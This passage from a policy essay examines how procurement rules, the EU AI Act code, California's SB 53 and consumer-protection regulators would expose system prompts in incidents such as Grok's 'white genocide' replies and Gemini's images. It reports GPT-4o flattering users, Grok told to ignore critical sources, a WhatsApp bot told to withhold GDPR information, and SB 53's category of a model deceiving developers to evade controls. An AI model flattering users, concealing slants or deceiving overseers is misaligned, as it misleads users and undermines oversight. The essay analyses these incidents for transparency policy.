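In almost every incident, the company holds the complete prompt, the log of edits and the test results, which would settle the remaining questions. Three US senators asked Google for some of this in 2024 but could not compel an answer. Laws and regulators can compel one, but most rules written specifically for AI came too late. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Of the main incidents, only WhatsApp's hidden notes came to light later than that. For the others, the question is what each rule would have revealed, to whom and how soon, if it had been in force.

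### A presidential order against "woke AI"

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, begins with examples of ideology distorting AI. In the first, "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for images. Trump did not name Google, but the description fits Gemini.

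He blamed the model's training, which had supposedly put diversity ahead of accuracy. The evidence on Gemini points more towards words added to users' requests, perhaps by a separately trained rewriter. An official looking for bias in the main model's training could therefore study its training documents and never ask for the rewriting rule.

Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", calls for factual accuracy and for acknowledging uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A company can therefore sell the government a slanted model if it is open about the slant, which it can show by disclosing "the LLM's system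 prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Because of the word "or", a vendor could provide evaluations and keep its prompt private.

The phrases "readily accessible" and "intentionally encode" also leave room for argument. In February 2025, anyone who turned on Grok's Think setting could see its instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. xAI could have argued that this made the instruction readily accessible, although it would still have had trouble meeting the truth-seeking principle. After the "white genocide" replies, xAI could have argued that it had not intentionally encoded anything, because the edit was unauthorised.

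The order does not help people who use Grok on X or Gemini at home. In it, Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", and he gave the public no right to enforce its principles in court. The order's leading example is Gemini's pictures, but its main rule does not clearly cover the product that made them, because the order defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses. That definition leaves out image generators like Imagen 2.

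### What a federal buyer gets to read

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, turned the order into instructions for buyers in December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, listed what agencies must request from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
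- summary documents known as model, system or data cards
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

System prompts appear instead in a second list, of material that an agency may request if it decides it needs more information, for example because the public will use the model. That list also covers content filters, bias tests and any instructions added by a reseller. For image generators, agencies must use the guidance only "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request.

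An agency that asks for the prompt receives it as part of its purchasing records, but the guidance doesn't require the agency to publish it or show it to the employee who types in a question. The order, however, makes its exception for judgments accessible to that employee. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

Existing contracts may also lack the new terms. Agencies should add these "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending a contract. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) notes that xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. That contract could run until about March 2027 without the new terms.

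Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, belonged to a coalition that told the budget office that Grok violated the order. The coalition cited the "white genocide" replies and Grok's doubts about the Holocaust death toll. Hickok writes that by March 2026 the government had kept expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Defense Department platform accessed by more than 3 million people. As a party to the complaint, Hickok is not neutral, but the text of the guidance supports most of the criticism. Hickok slightly overstates one point, that complaints about outputs go mostly to the vendor. Vought also required agencies to set up ways for their own staff to report violations, though neither channel is public.

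A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 set out more detailed rules. It gave military buyers template contract language and a form for choosing which transparency requirements to apply (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but the Pentagon's components may adapt the templates to each purchase, so a buyer can still choose not to ask for the prompt.

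The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has its own AI contract clause. The June 2026 draft required contractors to ensure that a model was "developed and monitored" in line with the unbiased AI principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The draft also included trade-secret protections. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft. The final clause took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause gives a contractor 72 hours to notify the government of a material violation.

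Suppose the neutrality requirement and the 72-hour deadline had both applied to Grok in May 2025, and an agency had obtained the system prompt when it signed its contract on 1 May. Someone edited the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. If the same edit had affected the agency's version of Grok, the agency's copy of the prompt would have been out of date. xAI would have had until early on 17 May to report the violation, but it told the public about the edit on 15 May. The agency might have learned more than the public, such as the wording of the edit, but only if its contract entitled it to ask.

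### The European file

The EU's AI Act reaches further than the American order because it covers products offered to the public. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how each model was designed, trained and tested, and to give that documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Businesses that build on the model receive a smaller set of documents, and the public receives a summary of the training content. None of these requirements mentions system prompts. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents.

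On 10 July 2025, the EU published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues explain that the Code's safety and security chapter calls for a "model specification", which should contain the system prompt, the principles the model is meant to follow, their order of priority and the topics the model should refuse. The people who evaluate the model should also receive this specification.

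This requirement is firmer than the American one because the prompt is part of the standard file. It also gives the prompt to people whose job is to test behaviour. But the Code has two weaknesses. It does not require companies to log prompt changes or re-evaluate a model after an edit, so an evaluator could have had Grok's prompt on file and missed the lines that someone added in February and May 2025. It also does not address the layers of instructions that different parties or programs can add. The instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts came from separate code and might have been missing from the file, as they were from GitHub.

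The Code binds only companies that accept it. In July 2025, xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the rest, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, declined to sign any of it. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but Article 53 mostly concerns the underlying model, and the notes to WhatsApp's bot were instructions for one application.

A political slant could still count as a systemic risk. One of the four risks the Code singles out is harmful manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs of large populations through persuasion or deception. A hidden instruction to a chatbot with millions of users might qualify if it were effective enough. The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so an incident doesn't have to injure anyone. Even then, the company would report to officials, and users would learn of the instruction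 only if the officials or the company published it.

### Laws written for catastrophes

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Almost everything in the definition of such an incident depends on death, injury or catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

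A politically slanted prompt would not meet this definition. In May 2025, xAI called the edit to Grok's prompt "unauthorized", a word that also appears in the law, but there it refers to changes to a model's weights (the numbers set by training) that result in death or bodily injury. The edit to Grok's prompt did not change the weights.

The flattering GPT-4o is a closer case, but the flattery almost certainly would not have been reportable under SB 53. New York Times reporters found people who had died after mental health crises involving ChatGPT, and SB 53 has a category for loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. But it would be a stretch to call this a loss of control, because GPT-4o was doing roughly what its training had rewarded and OpenAI withdrew the update without difficulty.

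The public would have learned little from a report anyway, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. SB 53 also requires companies to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but that report does not have to include the system prompt.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets severe harm but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Developers would still not have to report a biased or flattering chatbot if the harm fell below the threshold.

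### Investigators with the power to ask

Officials could obtain more of the evidence under older, broader laws. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and can order a company to hand over internal documents. In 2026 it issued demands to AI companies. In such an investigation, officials could ask for a prompt, its edit history and employees' messages about it. For GPT-4o, they could also ask for the testers' notes and the weight OpenAI gave to users' ratings, which disclosing the prompt would not reveal.

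The commission would need to explain how the company had misled or unfairly harmed consumers. Musk's description of Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" is vague enough for xAI to defend as advertising talk. OpenAI's promise not to intentionally compromise objectivity through ChatGPT's system messages is more specific, and the commission could compare it with the prompt. A drawback of enforcing only voluntary promises is that companies could respond by promising less.

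Investigations are also slow and mostly confidential. The public would usually see the evidence only if the commission filed a complaint or announced a settlement, perhaps years after a prompt had changed.

Data protection law fits the WhatsApp case best. Under the GDPR, the Irish Data Protection Commission can order a company to provide any information the Commission needs for its work, which would include the bot's current instructions. The GDPR also requires companies to make it easier for people to use rights such as erasure. An instruction not to mention the GDPR even when a user brings it up seems to conflict with that duty. The instruction not to recommend a regulator is harder to judge, because the duty does not expressly cover the right to complain, and WhatsApp's privacy policy already tells users about that right.

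Governments outside the United States have acted against Grok. Hickok mentions an investigation in Europe and Grok's removal from the market in Asia, but does not specify which outputs led to these actions. They are therefore not evidence that any official has examined the prompts behind the 2025 replies. A government can also remove a product to protect users without finding out what its instructions were.

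The table applies each rule to the incidents as if the rule had been in force at the time and covered the company. Even so, the purchasing rules would apply only to a version sold to a federal agency.

| Incident | US purchasing rules | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Consumer or data protection inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures, 2024 | Perhaps, to an agency that asked; weak for image tools | Main prompt to evaluators; perhaps not the rewriting rule | Not reportable | Could obtain the rule and pre-launch tests |
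| Grok's source filter, February 2025 | Unlikely, because it was brief | Unlikely without a change log | Not reportable | Could obtain the edit log |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | The "vibe" line on request, but it was not the cause | The prompt and some test results | Almost certainly not reportable | Could obtain training and trial records |
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Perhaps a notice after the event | Unlikely without a change log | Not reportable | Could obtain the wording and the author's name |
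| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Unlikely, because other code added the text | Only if the file covered every layer | Not reportable | Could obtain the old code and xAI's tests |
| WhatsApp's bot, 2026 | No, because it is a consumer service | Unlikely, because the notes belonged to an application | Not reportable | Could obtain the bot's current instructions |

In every incident, the investigator could learn the most but would start only after something had gone wrong. None of the rules would have automatically shown users the instruction while it was in use.

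### What users know and want to see

Users have had little say in these rules. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts from company publications and public collections and sorted the contents into seven topics, such as the chatbot's role, its communication style and its safety rules. They then used real examples of each topic in an online survey. They excluded one of the 110 people who completed it for answering in French.

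Of the remaining 109 respondents, 43.1% knew that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected something similar, and only 11.9% had no idea. Awareness may be lower among the general public, since 44% of the respondents used AI at least daily. People can also easily claim to have suspected a mechanism once a survey has described it.

When asked about disclosure, 67.9% of respondents definitely wanted some transparency, 21.1% wanted it in certain situations and 11% did not want it. Those who wanted it in certain situations mentioned medical, legal and financial advice, or wanted an explanation when a chatbot refused an innocent request. One wrote that they would be curious about "ideological shaping" in answers on politics or psychology.

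Respondents agreed less on what companies should show. The most common choice was the complete prompt (27.0%), followed by a summary (22.8%). Many wanted the information at more than one point. 59.8% wanted it when they first used a product, 54.6% in the product's settings, and 54.6% whenever the system changed. A notice of changes would have been most useful to Grok's users in February and May 2025, but none of the AI rules in the table requires one.

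Of the respondents, 72.5% accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, 57% saw a danger of misuse and 40% thought that political actors might exploit the text. Most still wanted disclosure. Respondents were much less worried about companies' brands or legal liability. One said that was a problem for the company, "but that is no concern of mine".

Respondents might not read a long prompt even if they had it, but a few readers can be enough to expose an instruction, as when users found Grok's source filter.

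### The argument over compulsory disclosure

One reason to require disclosure by law is that voluntary promises are weak, since even xAI let its public prompt files fall behind its products. A legal requirement would also keep a company that discloses from bearing all the criticism while its competitors stay silent. It would help most with instructions that users cannot detect from the answers, such as Grok's source filter.

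A law could address companies' security objection by exempting passages such as detailed rules about weapons from publication and letting an independent evaluator read them. It could still require companies to publish rules on elections, public figures or users' legal rights. It is harder to settle who decides which passages are dangerous, because a company could label an embarrassing instruction as a security measure.

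In the United States, companies could also object that a disclosure law would compel them to speak. X won a similar argument in 2024, when a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A system prompt about political topics also expresses editorial judgments, so xAI or Google could argue that forcing them to publish it would be compelled speech too. Supporters of disclosure could reply that the state would be asking only for an existing text that operates a commercial product, without requiring the company to write an opinion. The outcome would be uncertain. Purchasing rules avoid much of this difficulty because a company can decline to sell to the government.

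Government purchasing power can also put political pressure on the wording of prompts. *Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann and colleagues, warns that governments could use it to make companies add, weaken or remove instructions. Executive Order 14319 gives some grounds for this worry. The order calls for neutrality but names only one "ideological dogma", diversity, equity and inclusion, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. Vought's guidance drops the reference to diversity from the neutrality principle, which makes the rule more even-handed on paper, but companies hoping for federal contracts still know what the order says. If officials will inspect a company's prompt, the company has a reason to write one that pleases them, and it may use the same prompt for everyone else.

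Disclosure to the public as well as the government would reduce this danger, because outsiders could see wording that a company had added to satisfy officials. But the company might make the same change through training instead.

One objection is that disclosed prompts may give false confidence. Prompts control behaviour imperfectly, so a company could publish a neutral prompt for a model that its training has made partisan. Neumann and colleagues call this a "compliance illusion". They point out that Vought's guidance requests information about prompts under several headings but not under model evaluations, as if reading the prompts were enough.

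This is a good reason to require more than the prompt. Neumann and colleagues recommend combining the prompt's text with evidence of how the model behaves, covering every layer of instructions, and recording each version with the reason for the change. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has already committed to some of this on a small scale. It will control and document changes to its own prompts in a trial that uses language models to assess suppliers' applications. With a comparable record for Grok, an investigator could have looked up who changed the prompt on 14 May 2025, what they wrote and whether anyone had approved it.
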